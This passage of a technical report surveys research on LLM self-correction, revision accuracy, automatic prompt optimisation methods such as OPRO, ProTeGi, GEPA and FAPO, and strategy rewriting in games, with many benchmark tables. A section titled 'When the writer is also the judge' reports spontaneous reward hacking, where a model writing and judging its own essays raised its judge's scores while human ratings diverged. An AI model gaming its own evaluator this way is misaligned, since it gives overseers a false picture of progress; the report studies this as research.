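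| Task (GPT-4) | One attempt | Self-critique | Exact checker names first error | Exact checker, 15 fresh attempts, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 made the opposite error when checking answers. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often citing connections that did not exist, and then replaced good answers with worse ones.

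Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of criticism comes from having many guesses and a reliable way to recognise a correct one. The last column supports this for three of the tasks. In Blocksworld, though, the content of the criticism seems to have helped. The model succeeded 60 times when told only that its plan was wrong, and 87 times when told which move failed first.

Newer models and better instructions changed the result for Blocksworld. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) tested models from October 2024 on 600 problems of the same type. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5% through self-critique alone, and to 89.3% with a majority vote over five critiques. An exact checker in the same loop gave 91.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma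 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld.

The instructions to the critic account for most of this, since Gemini could check plans accurately once a person had told it how. The full critique prompt contained the rules of the domain and a procedure for checking each action: look up its preconditions, verify that they hold, and write out the resulting state. On 1,000 slightly harder problems, this prompt raised Gemini's accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%. Without the rules, final accuracy was 74.4%, and without the rules or the procedure it was 64.0%. When the prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning about the plan, accuracy ended at 57.5%, barely above where it started.

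### When a revision helps

Revision does two things at once. It repairs some wrong answers and damages some right ones. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks (this f is a plain number, unrelated to the score function f(c) above). Out of N tasks, the model starts with aN right answers and (1 − a)N wrong ones. Revision adds (1 − a)fN right answers and removes abN, so the new accuracy is:

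a′ = a + (1 − a)f − ab

This is higher than a only if (1 − a)f is greater than ab, or equivalently:

f / b > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side grows quickly as the model gets better. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition and notes that the right-hand side is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. A model that is 95% accurate and changes more than one in 19 of its correct answers to wrong ones can't improve its accuracy, even if it corrects every mistake.

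The condition also clarifies the GPT-4 result on GSM8K, where the number of correct answers fell from 191 of 200 to 183 in the first round. Since only nine answers were initially wrong, Reitich calculates that GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones and corrected between zero and nine wrong ones. Eight new errors and no corrections would be hard to attribute to chance, but 17 new errors and nine corrections could easily be noise. Huang and colleagues' published totals do not show which occurred.

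Prajapati and Mohite (2026) report a much more extreme case in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*. They ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval. Its first programs were right on 156 of them, or 95.1%. In a second call, they asked the model to check each program for errors. It fixed 4 of the 8 wrong programs and broke 51 of the 156 right ones, so f = 0.50 and b = 0.33. The ratio f/b was about 1.5, but at this accuracy it had to exceed 19.5 for the second call to improve accuracy. The model finished with 109 correct programs, or 66.5%.

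The main cause was an instruction in the second prompt to always present a final function, which led the model to rewrite programs that already worked. Prajapati and Mohite then tried more cautious designs. Some used a gate, a rule that skips the second call if the first response already contains a complete block of code.

| Second call on HumanEval | Gate | Fixed | Broken | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
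| Must always output a function | No | 4 | 51 | 66.5% |
| No forced rewrite | No | 2 | 0 | 96.3% |
| Reply "correct" unless there is a specific bug | Yes | 0 | 0 | 95.1% |
| Must always output a function | Yes | 0 | 1 | 94.5% |

The gate kept the programs from being damaged by preventing revision on 163 of the 164 problems. Dropping the forced rewrite did better by only two programs, and the resulting score matched what the model achieved with a different prompt and no revision.

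On 500 GSM8K problems, the original second call fixed five answers and broke one, raising accuracy from 85.4% to 86.2%. It fixed only 7% of the wrong answers (f), but it broke just 0.2% of the right ones (b), so f/b was 29, and a ratio of about 6 was enough for revision to raise accuracy. More than 10 of the 11 points that Prajapati and Mohite report over direct prompting, which scored 75.0%, came from the first call, which used a different prompt from the direct test. They also recommend revision when accuracy is below 85%, but the condition doesn't give a fixed cut-off, because f and b depend on the task and the prompt as well as the model.

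### What newer models do

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) is the broadest recent test, covering 29 open-weight models, some of them trained to reason at length. Zhang tested them on grade-school math problems (GSM8K), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and questions about whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations (Corr2Cause). Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Huang and colleagues' finding that revision always hurts therefore does not hold in general, but revision lowered accuracy in nearly half of all cases, so its effect is hard to predict without measuring it on the model and task in question.

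A model can judge its answers quite well and still lose accuracy by revising them. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, a ratio of 6.4. But because it started at 89% accuracy, it needed a ratio of 8.4 to avoid a loss, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. On GSM8K, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B started at about 80% and gained 6.5 points, correcting 48% of its wrong answers and changing 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones.

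The largest gain on GSM8K was Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17.4% to 43.0%. In Galeone and colleagues' experiment, however, the same model got 84% of these problems right, in a usable format, with an optimised prompt, so revision partly made up for a low starting score. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 correct answers to 1,216 on GSM8K, but it hit a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens on about half of its first answers, so this isn't a fair test of what a reasoning model does after it has finished thinking.

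Zhang also compared five revision prompts on BoolQ with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it the least, while wordings that pushed the model to switch changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three models and found that the strongest corrected the smallest share of its errors. After three rounds, GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors and a Claude model 61%. The stronger DeepSeek model corrected 20% in the first round and no more after that. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. The paper attributes the difference to strong models mostly making mistakes in setting up the problem, which they are likely to repeat when they look again. Three models are not enough to establish a trend, but if it is real, higher accuracy a both raises the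 required ratio and lowers f.

*RefineBench* (2025) reports a similar weakness in open-ended work. It uses checklists to score answers to 1,000 problems in 11 fields. Most models, including reasoning models, gained little from five rounds of refinement without feedback. The reasoning models kept revising points they had already covered. Most models improved a great deal when told what their answers were missing.

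In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Chen and colleagues conclude that unaided revision seems most useful when the task has explicit requirements that the model can check its answer against. Bohnet and colleagues' planning results fit this well. Chen and colleagues also observe that papers on purely intrinsic correction have become rare, and that almost every new system gets its criticism from an external source, such as running code or searching documents. Another group of researchers trains models to correct themselves, but that changes the weights.

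### Telling the model what is wrong

A model that receives accurate feedback doesn't have to find its error, but it still has to use the feedback to correct it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models do this in *CCTU*, a benchmark of 200 tasks in which an agent must use tools while obeying about seven kinds of constraint at once. A constraint might limit the number of tool calls, require one tool before another, or fix the format of the reply. After each step, a program checks for violations and gives the agent detailed feedback on any it finds.

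Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its violations, the highest rate among nine models. The other eight all corrected less than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%. Reasoning at length before acting helped some models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but not others.

These corrections made a large difference to the results. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15% of tasks without breaking a rule, and 34% if a repaired violation counted as obeying the rule. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.2 were 18% and 25%. GPT-5.2 broke fewer rules, but Claude was better at repairing violations.

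Even detailed, accurate feedback often failed. Ye and colleagues found that some models, while correcting one parameter of a tool call, also changed others that had been right, just as revision damages correct answers. They did not test the models without feedback, so the benchmark does not show how much the feedback helped.

Outside feedback can also be wrong. Reitich showed Llama 3.2 a Mistral model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. Alone, Llama got 83.8% right and Mistral got 34.6%. After reading Mistral's solutions, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but abandoned 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. When Mistral read Llama's solutions instead, its accuracy rose to 85.2%. To help, feedback has to be more reliable than the answer it is meant to improve.

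### The gap between generating and verifying

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits the repair rate into two factors. To fix a wrong answer, the system must first flag it, with probability d, and then replace it with a right one, with probability r:

f = d × r

The damage rate d splits in the same way, into the chance of flagging a right answer by mistake and the chance of then making it wrong. On the Self-Refine maths problems, d was close to zero because the model rarely flagged anything as wrong. Detecting an error isn't enough to correct it. If the system flags a false claim about an obscure compound without supplying the correct value, the model has to guess again, and r is close to zero if it never learned the fact.

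Without new information, a model can improve its answers only by judging answers better than it produces them, or by using the extra tokens to do more work. *Mind the Gap* (2024) studies the first possibility. The model writes many answers to each question, scores them itself, and keeps those it scores highest. The accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers is called the generation–verification gap. For example, if 60 of 100 answers are right and the model keeps 50, of which 40 are right, accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, a gap of 20 points. The gap is zero if the scores are unrelated to correctness, and negative if the model scores its typical mistakes higher than correct answers.

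The usual reason to expect a positive gap is that checking is often easier than solving. Colouring a large network takes a long search, but confirming that a colouring works takes only a quick look at each connection. Stechly and colleagues doubt that this applies to language models, which may draw on similar text for both tasks instead of carrying out either procedure. GPT-4's rejection of nearly all correct colourings supports their doubt. Bohnet and colleagues' results suggest that the checking procedure does help if the prompt makes the model follow it.

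*Mind the Gap* reports relative gaps on GSM8K for seven sizes of Qwen-1.5, an open model family. The gaps were small, and they varied erratically with size when the model judged its answers through a multiple-choice question: 7.5% with 7 billion parameters, −6.1% with 14 billion and 4.6% with 72 billion. When the model reasoned in writing before giving a score, the gap was steadier, from about zero in the smallest model to 2.5% in the largest. These results come from older models on one test, but they suggest that the method of checking matters at least as much as model size.

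### When the writer is also the judge

A model's judgement can also become less trustworthy during refinement, because the model writes each new draft to score well on that judgement. It can then raise its score without improving at what the score is supposed to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) tested self-refinement on essays. The same model acted as writer and judge, with a different prompt for each role. In each round, the judge gave the essay a score and comments, and the writer revised it. People also rated the essays by the same criteria. Over the rounds, the judge's scores rose and diverged from the human ratings, although nobody had trained or instructed the model to exploit the judge. Anyone relying on the judge's scores alone would have seen steady progress. Nobody seems to have directly repeated this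 experiment with newer models.

A related bias appears in translation. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation, with nine models and seven language pairs, in which refinement mainly improved fluency, style and terminology and was much less consistent at making the translation more faithful to the original. The revised text moved towards what the refining model would have written itself, whether or not that fixed the draft's faults. Some of Self-Refine's gains may come from the same bias, since Madaan and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of human judges on several tasks, including to judge its own drafts. However, GPT-4's choices agreed with people's blind choices 68% to 82% of the time on three tasks, so the bias probably doesn't explain all of the gains.

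## Rewriting an instruction against a score

If tasks with known answers are available, a loop can check the model's answers against them instead of relying on the model to judge its own work. The proposer may misjudge why an attempt failed, but a bad rewrite will usually score badly on the selection set, and the loop will then drop it.

Scoring instructions takes far more model calls than writing them. Comparing 50 instructions on 300 tasks takes 15,000 attempts, while writing them may take only 50 calls to the proposer. The main search methods differ in what input the proposer gets and in how they divide the attempts among candidates.

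### Sampling and ranking

In Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a 2022 method by Zhou and colleagues, the proposer generates candidate instructions from examples, without using scores. To save attempts, APE can first test every candidate on a small part of the data, drop the weakest, and test the rest on new examples. It then scores only the last few candidates on all the data.

Ranking the guesses also matters, since APE did better on all 24 of its original tasks than an earlier method that used the model's guess without searching or selecting. On 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, APE's instructions matched or beat human-written ones on 17. But the proposer never receives information about failures, so APE can't correct a fault that all the guesses share.

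### Learning from earlier scores

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, a method that shows the proposer the 20 best instructions so far, ordered from lowest score to highest, along with three example problems. In each round the proposer writes eight new instructions, and the loop scores them and updates the list.

The proposer has to find a pattern in the scores. Yang and colleagues tested this ability separately on a problem with two unknown numbers. When the error fell as one number went from 7 to 6 to 5, GPT-4 was the most likely of three models to try 4 next.

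"Large Language Models as Optimizers" scored instructions on about 260 school maths problems from the GSM8K training set, using PaLM 2-L, a 2023 Google model, to solve them. Accuracy was 60.5% with the starting instruction and reached 78.2% in round 6 with "Let's do the math!" By round 107 it had risen two more points, to 80.2%, with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."

On the 1,319 test problems, the final instruction also scored 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% for no instruction. This comparison slightly favors the final instruction, because Yang and colleagues reported the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models. With text-bison, another Google model, the best OPRO instruction scored 68.5% and the best existing one 65.6%.

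Small changes in wording had large effects. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5% on the test set, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored only 49.4%, although it combines two instructions that each scored higher. A proposer can't predict such results from the meaning of the words, which is one reason to try eight versions at once.

This sensitivity was probably extreme because this version of PaLM 2-L had not been trained to follow instructions. *Prompt Optimization with Minimal Unlabeled Input via Meta-Reasoning* (Sun and Wu, 2026) tested OPRO's published GSM8K prompt on GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025. The model scored 91.0% with that prompt and 87.2% with a plain request. The proposer's ability also matters. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) examines the method's limitations when small models such as LLaMa-2 do the rewriting.

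### Criticism in place of a gradient

A score shows which instruction works better but not why. ProTeGi, the method in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023), adds an explanation. Its name for the explanation, a "textual gradient", comes from ordinary model training. There, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the error, and the algorithm moves the weights the other way. ProTeGi replaces this calculation with two calls to a language model:

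g = Criticise(c, wrong answers)

c′ = Edit(c, g)

The first call describes what is wrong with an instruction, given a batch of its failures, and the second rewrites the instruction to fix the fault. The method then paraphrases the results to get more candidates and uses beam search, keeping the best few and expanding each of them in the next round. According to *Introducing MAPO* (2024), which builds on the method, the usual settings are batches of 64 examples and six rounds, with four prompts kept in each round.

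ProTeGi's gradient is only an analogy. A small enough step against a real gradient reduces the error, but a written criticism can be wrong, so ProTeGi still has to score every edit. The survey *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023) reports that ProTeGi improved on the initial prompt by up to 31% on tasks such as detecting fake news, though that is the best case and not a typical result.

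TextGrad extends the analogy to pipelines, in which several model calls pass text to one another. It sends criticism of the final answer back through the steps that produced it, much as training sends error signals back through a network's layers. For instance, if an answer lacks a date, TextGrad may criticise the summary for leaving it out, and then suggest that the summarising prompt ask for dates.

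### Populations and combinations

Promptbreeder keeps a population of prompts, has a model write variants, and retains those that score better. It also evolves the instructions for writing variants. If "add a way to check the answer" tends to produce better prompts than "make this shorter", Promptbreeder uses the first instruction more often and may rewrite it too. It can therefore improve how it searches, although selection still depends on the solver's scores.

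MIPROv2 mostly searches over combinations of an instruction and a set of worked examples. For each prompt in a pipeline, it prepares several candidates of each, collecting the examples from the solver's own successful attempts. The version that Agrawal and colleagues tested had 18 of each, so one prompt has 18 × 18 = 324 combinations, and a pipeline with two prompts has 324², or about 105,000.

Trying every combination of instruction and examples would take too many evaluations, so MIPROv2 uses Bayesian optimisation. It starts by treating all the options equally, scores some combinations, and estimates from the results which choices are more common among the good ones. It then tries more combinations with those choices, updates the estimate, and finally validates the most promising combinations. This works well for finding an instruction and examples that suit each other, but the search is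 limited to the options prepared at the start.

### GEPA

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) combines written criticism with a population of prompts. Agrawal and colleagues divide the training data into a feedback set, from which the proposer learns, and a selection set, on which only the scores count. The pool of candidates starts with one simple version of the pipeline. Each round then goes as follows:

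1. Pick a candidate from the pool, and one of its prompts to edit.
2. Run it on a minibatch of three tasks from the feedback set. Record the inputs, reasoning and outputs of each step, the score, and any written feedback from the scoring program.
3. Give the proposer the current prompt and these records, and ask for a new prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same three tasks, and discard it unless its average score is higher.
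5. If it passes, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

The feedback can be much more informative than a score. In the Wikipedia search tasks, it lists the relevant documents the pipeline has not yet found. The proposer's standing instruction includes a request to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task", since the solver may not have this information later.

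The minibatch check takes few attempts but is unreliable. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, a rewrite that is no better than the old prompt still outscores it on a minibatch of three tasks about 34% of the time. The full scoring in step 5 guards against such luck but takes far more attempts. For one question-answering task, the selection set had 300 questions and the whole budget was 6,871 attempts. GEPA called the proposer 64 times, but the budget allowed full scoring of at most about 20 rewrites.

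#### One round by hand

The invented invoice agent from the start of this report shows why step 1 doesn't simply pick the best candidate. The original prompt c₀ asks for the due date, c₁ adds the rule for payment terms, and c₂ also has the rule to read all dates with the day first. Suppose the 20 invoices in the selection set divide like this:

| Invoices | c₀ right | c₁ right | c₂ right |
|---|---|---|---|
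| 6 with the month written out | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 with payment terms | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 American, month as a number | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 British, month as a number | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 16 | 14 |

The pool contains c₀ and c₁, and GEPA picks c₁. The minibatch has two British invoices and one with the month written out. With c₁, the solver gets one of the three right, and the feedback gives the correct dates. The proposer writes c₂, which gets all three right and passes the minibatch check. On the selection set, c₂ scores 14 out of 20, while c₁ scored 16. Greedy acceptance would reject c₂, but GEPA adds it to the pool.

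For the next round, GEPA finds the highest score on each invoice and the candidates that achieve it. It removes c₀, because c₁ does at least as well on every invoice and better on some. It keeps c₁ and c₂, because each is right on some invoices where the other is wrong. These two form the Pareto front. GEPA picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to the number of invoices on which it has the top score. c₁ has the top score on 16 invoices and c₂ on 14, so the chance of picking c₁ is 16/30 (53%) and the chance of picking c₂ is 14/30 (47%).

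If it picks c₂ and the minibatch includes an American invoice, the proposer will get an example where the day-first rule fails. It can then write c₃, which reads British dates day first and American dates month first, and could get all 20 right. A greedy loop might also find c₃, but only by guessing from British failures that the rule needs an exception.

#### A real sequence of rewrites

Agrawal and colleagues published the prompts from a run on PUPA, a privacy task in which the pipeline must get help from an outside model without revealing the user's personal information. The first prompt did little more than ask for a privacy-preserving request, and scored 82.3. The first published rewrite added rules for removing or generalising names, dates, places and links, and scored 91.0. A later one gave more specific advice, such as labelling invented characters as fictional and describing a course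 instead of giving its code, and scored 94.4. The next published version is longer and scored 94.7.

Most of the improvement thus came from specifying what "private" meant for this task. The advice about course codes probably came from a single query in a minibatch, which shows how easily details of the examples can end up in a general instruction.

### GEPA's test results

Agrawal and colleagues tested the optimisers on six tasks, with GPT-4.1 mini, a model from April 2025, as both solver and proposer. HotpotQA requires several Wikipedia searches to answer a question, and HoVer requires several to find the evidence for a claim. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output. AIME is a mathematics competition for school students, and LiveBench-Math is a mix of maths problems. The budget for each task was the number of attempts MIPROv2 used, which ranged from 2,270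 to 6,926.

| Test task (size) | Start | MIPROv2 | TextGrad | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (300) | 38.0 | 58.0 | 62.3 | 69.0 |
| HoVer (300) | 46.3 | 48.3 | 47.7 | 51.7 |
| IFBench (294) | 47.8 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.7 |
| PUPA (221) | 78.6 | 83.4 | 85.7 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2025 (30, five runs each) | 49.3 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math (about 120) | 58.2 | 61.8 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 58.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

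GEPA came first on every task, but HotpotQA and PUPA account for almost two thirds of its total gain. Its runs with this model cost $86 in total. Prompts it had written for the smaller Qwen3 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 mini, raising that model's average to 62.0.

The rule for picking candidates seems to matter a lot. On four of the tasks with Qwen3 8B, always rewriting the best candidate raised the average by 6.1 points, beam search raised it by 5.1, and GEPA's rule raised it by 12.4. On IFBench, always rewriting the best candidate lowered the score from 36.9 to 30.4. An extra step that merges prompts from different branches of the search raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by about one point but lowered Qwen3 8B's by more than two.

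The published scores come from single optimisation runs. *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the GPT-4.1 mini experiment three times with a stronger proposer, Claude Opus 4.6. GEPA's average score was 64.5, almost the same as the published one, although the starting prompts scored lower in this setup, at 46.1. On AIME, the score rose only from 51.1 to 52.7. The original ten-point gain on AIME was only three questions out of 30, so it may well have been luck.

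GEPA also raised the average score of the newer GPT-5.4-mini, from 42.7 to 53.5. Its HotpotQA score rose by less than one point, compared with about 30 points for GPT-4.1 mini in the same study. The older model had started much lower on HotpotQA, at 37.1 compared with 55.6 for the newer one.

The failures explain much of that difference. HotpotQA counts an answer as right only if it exactly matches the reference, and GPT-4.1 mini often gave a correct answer in too many words or declined to answer. When Kassianik and colleagues used their own optimiser, an instruction to be brief raised accuracy on the selection set from 39.2% to 65.7%, and a rule to always answer raised it to 70.3%. GEPA's largest published gain is on the same task with the same model, so that gain probably also came largely from the form of the answers rather than from better research.

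### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. They used Qwen3 8B, an open model from 2025, and gave GRPO 24,000 attempts on every task.

| Test task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
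| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better on five of the six tasks, although its lead on LiveBench-Math is only about one question. The often-quoted figure of 35 times fewer attempts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. GEPA used most of its attempts to score candidates, and needed only 79 to 737 attempts on the feedback set to find its best prompts.

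This is good evidence that written feedback produces more improvement per attempt when attempts are scarce, but much weaker evidence about which method eventually performs better. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent reinforcement learning projects often use hundreds of thousands of attempts. In their own experiments, they mostly trained a small set of added weights, though a run that trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer gave similar results. GRPO's one-point gain on HotpotQA is surprisingly small if better-formed answers raise Qwen3 8B's score as much as they raised GPT-4.1 mini's, so the training may have been far from its best.

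AIME is the exception, which fits the distinction between knowing what to do and being able to do it. The pipeline is a single request to reason through a problem, so a better prompt can add little except general advice, while training can make the reasoning more reliable.

### Which tasks gain

FAPO is the newest of these optimisers, and it helps to separate what wording can fix from what it can't. Its proposer is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which examines every step of the pipeline and sorts the failures by cause. It tries prompt edits first. If the remaining failures seem to come from the pipeline's structure, it may change the pipeline too. Kassianik and colleagues, who work mostly at Cisco and developed FAPO, compared it with GEPA on the same six tasks and three models. These are the average results of three runs with GPT-5.4-mini:

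| Test task | Start | GEPA | FAPO | What FAPO changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 55.6 | 56.2 | 69.6 | Prompts |
| LiveBench-Math | 31.8 | 57.3 | 67.0 | Prompts |
| PUPA | 87.8 | 88.8 | 95.1 | Prompts |
| AIME | 30.0 | 38.4 | 33.8 | Prompts |
| HoVer | 26.3 | 31.8 | 80.3 | Prompts and pipeline |
| IFBench | 24.5 | 48.4 | 86.1 | Prompts and pipeline |

FAPO won 15 of 18 comparisons across the three models, and its average lead over all 18 was 14.1 points. In the 12 comparisons where it changed only prompts, it won 9 and its average lead was 4.3 points. In the other six, on HoVer and IFBench, its average lead was 33.8 points.

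Prompt rewriting helps most when the solver can do the work but hasn't been told exactly what the scorer accepts. For example, GPT-5.4-mini started with a low score on LiveBench-Math partly because it often gave very short or malformed final answers that the scoring program couldn't read. At least part of the 25-point gain with GEPA must therefore have come from fixing the output.

Labelling conventions are similar. In one security task, the solver matches a description of a software flaw to one of 263 official categories. FAPO added the official database's labelling conventions to the prompt, and GPT-5's accuracy on 827 test cases rose from 72.1% to 76.1%. The gain was seven points on the cases FAPO had learned from. A smaller security model's accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.0%, but errors remained on descriptions that fit more than one category.

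Weaker models can also gain from being given a method. Sun and Wu's system, MR.PEA, starts with only a task description, one question without a known answer, and the required answer format. The model writes strategies for the task and criteria for judging answers, and makes up a new test question with a reference answer. It then rewrites the prompt, compares the old and new versions on the question, and repeats this for at most ten rounds.

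Sun and Wu tested MR.PEA with GPT-4.1-nano on GSM8K and 22 types of difficult reasoning problem from Big-Bench Hard. Average accuracy on Big-Bench Hard was 58.9% with a plain request, 65.2% with a request to think step by step, 73.7% with the best earlier method without labels, and 79.1% with MR.PEA. The advertised 7.4% gain is a relative improvement over that earlier method, equal to 5.4 percentage points. Web searches helped on only three of the 22 types, by four to seven points.

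This looks more encouraging than the results on self-correction, but the tasks are different. MR.PEA has to choose better instructions often enough, rather than find the error in a particular answer, and a plain request left the small model a lot of room to improve. Clearer formatting may explain some of the gain, because an answer had to appear between the right tags to count. MR.PEA also beat two methods that do use labels, but Sun and Wu reused prompts published for those methods instead of optimising them for GPT-4.1-nano, so this doesn't show that labels are unnecessary.

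The gain nearly disappeared with stronger models. In recognising geometric shapes, MR.PEA raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy to 72.8%, from 62.8% with a prompt to think step by step. GPT-4.1 rose from 74.0% to 74.4% and DeepSeek-V3 from 70.4% to 70.8%, or about one more correct answer out of 250 for each. The step-by-step prompt already gave these larger models most of the benefit they could get from prompting.

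*Metatuning* (Chattopadhyay, Dandekar and Roy, 2025) found a similar pattern in mathematics. A second model judges the solver's answers, and the loop adds the problems the solver failed, with correct solutions, to its prompt. The experiments used 100 problems from MATH-500, a set of mostly competition-style questions. With ten problems set aside for learning, GPT-4o improved from 59 to 64 correct answers on the other 90, and Gemini 1.5 Flash from 39 to 45. With 30 set aside, GPT-4o fell from 47 to 45 out of 70, so more examples didn't reliably help.

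A prompt to reason step by step and then reflect helped GPT-4o more, with 71 of 90 answers right, and adding the solved failures raised that only to 72. The paper also reports that the combination lowered Gemini's accuracy by up to 33 points, but those figures are suspect because the starting scores listed for Gemini are identical to GPT-4o's, including an erroneous row that lists 70 answers when only 60 problems remained.

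Chattopadhyay and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on CLEVRER, a set of questions about short videos of moving and colliding objects. The model answered 319 of 620 questions correctly without help and 320 when the prompt included two failed questions with their solutions. The researchers suggest that a few written examples can convey a rule of algebra but not how objects move. That is plausible, since better text doesn't help a model see a collision it has missed. But this test used a different model and only two examples, so it can't show that video caused the lack of improvement.

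Rewriting prompts also can't add a step that the pipeline lacks. On HoVer, the original pipeline searches at most three times. FAPO extended this to four or five searches with several queries each, which can find documents that the original pipeline would miss even with better prompts. On IFBench, it added ordinary code that enforces the required format after the model answers. The results varied widely between runs, partly because FAPO didn't always find a useful change to the pipeline. With GPT-4.1 mini on HoVer, the average was 84.4 and the standard deviation was 17.3.

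Prompt rewriting has its weakest record on competition maths. On AIME, FAPO changed the three models' scores by between −2.2 and +3.8 points relative to the starting prompt, a result Kassianik and colleagues call inconclusive. GEPA scored higher than FAPO with all three models, but it beat the starting prompt by more than two points only with GPT-5.4-mini, which lost AIME points to malformed answers.

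## Rewriting strategy between games

Games provide outside feedback without anyone preparing questions and answers. The rules produce a score, and software can play as many games as the budget allows. But the score arrives only after many moves, and in a game with dice, cards or random tiles it depends partly on luck. The proposer has to work out from a few transcripts which of several hundred moves mattered, and the loop has to distinguish a better strategy from a lucky batch of games.

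Rewriting strategy text has produced a large gain in a simple grid world, moderate gains in poker and almost no gain in 2048. It has also produced a gain in the board game Settlers of Catan, though the evidence for that is weaker.

### The 2048 experiment

The 2048 result comes from *Merge and Conquer*, published in October 2025. The researchers first had models play without any written strategy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasoned before each move, consistently reached a 512 tile, but each game took well over an hour. GPT-4o finished a game in a few minutes but got no further than 256. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o as the solver and Claude as the proposer.

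In each round, GPT-4o played 20 games with the same strategy in its prompt. Claude then revised the strategy using the game histories and GPT-4o's reasoning. This continued for 25 rounds, or 500 games. Each revised strategy replaced the previous one, whether or not the scores had improved.

In the second arm of the experiment, Claude wrote code instead of advice, and a program rather than a language model chose the moves. The program used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible continuations from the current board and favours moves that lead to good positions. It scored positions with a value function, a short piece of Python that turns a board into a number. After every ten games, Claude received the game histories and the latest function, and wrote a new one. This arm ran for 30 cycles, or 300 games.

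In early trials of the code arm, the functions improved for a while and then quickly got worse, so the researchers added rollback. After every five cycles, the program picked one of the last five functions at random, with better odds for those with higher average scores. Claude continued from that function, and the program discarded the other four.

| Result | Text arm (500 games) | Code arm (300 games) |
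|---|---|---|
| Reached 2048 | 0% | 5.3% |
| Highest tile 1024 | 0% | 28.0% |
| Highest tile 512 | 1.5% | 21.3% |
| Highest tile 256 | 25.2% | 14.7% |
| Highest tile 128 | 49.4% | 16.0% |
| Highest tile 64 or lower | 24.0% | 14.7% |
| Score below 5,000 | 99.2% | 29.3% |
| Score above 10,000 | 0% | 42.4% |
| Trend in average score | +12.3 per round | +473.2 per cycle |

The researchers concluded that the text arm showed no consistent improvement. Its scores were also very low. Building a 128 tile out of 2s earns 768 points and building a 256 earns 1,792, so the tiles in the table suggest an average of very roughly 1,500 points. A player that always makes the first legal move in the order up, left, right, down averaged 2,060 and 2,473 points on two small sets of games, according to RSI-Bench, a benchmark site for self-improving agents. GPT-4o with Claude's strategies may have played no better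 than this simple player.

The code arm improved most abruptly at cycle 11, and the researchers compared the functions from before and after. The older function gave a fixed bonus when the largest tile was in a corner. The new one gave partial credit for being near a corner, with a preference for the bottom right. It also rewarded a "snake", an arrangement in which the tiles decrease in a zigzag across the rows, and it added a measure of smoothness. For two neighbouring tiles a and b, this measure adds:

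1 / (1 + |log₂ a − log₂ b|)

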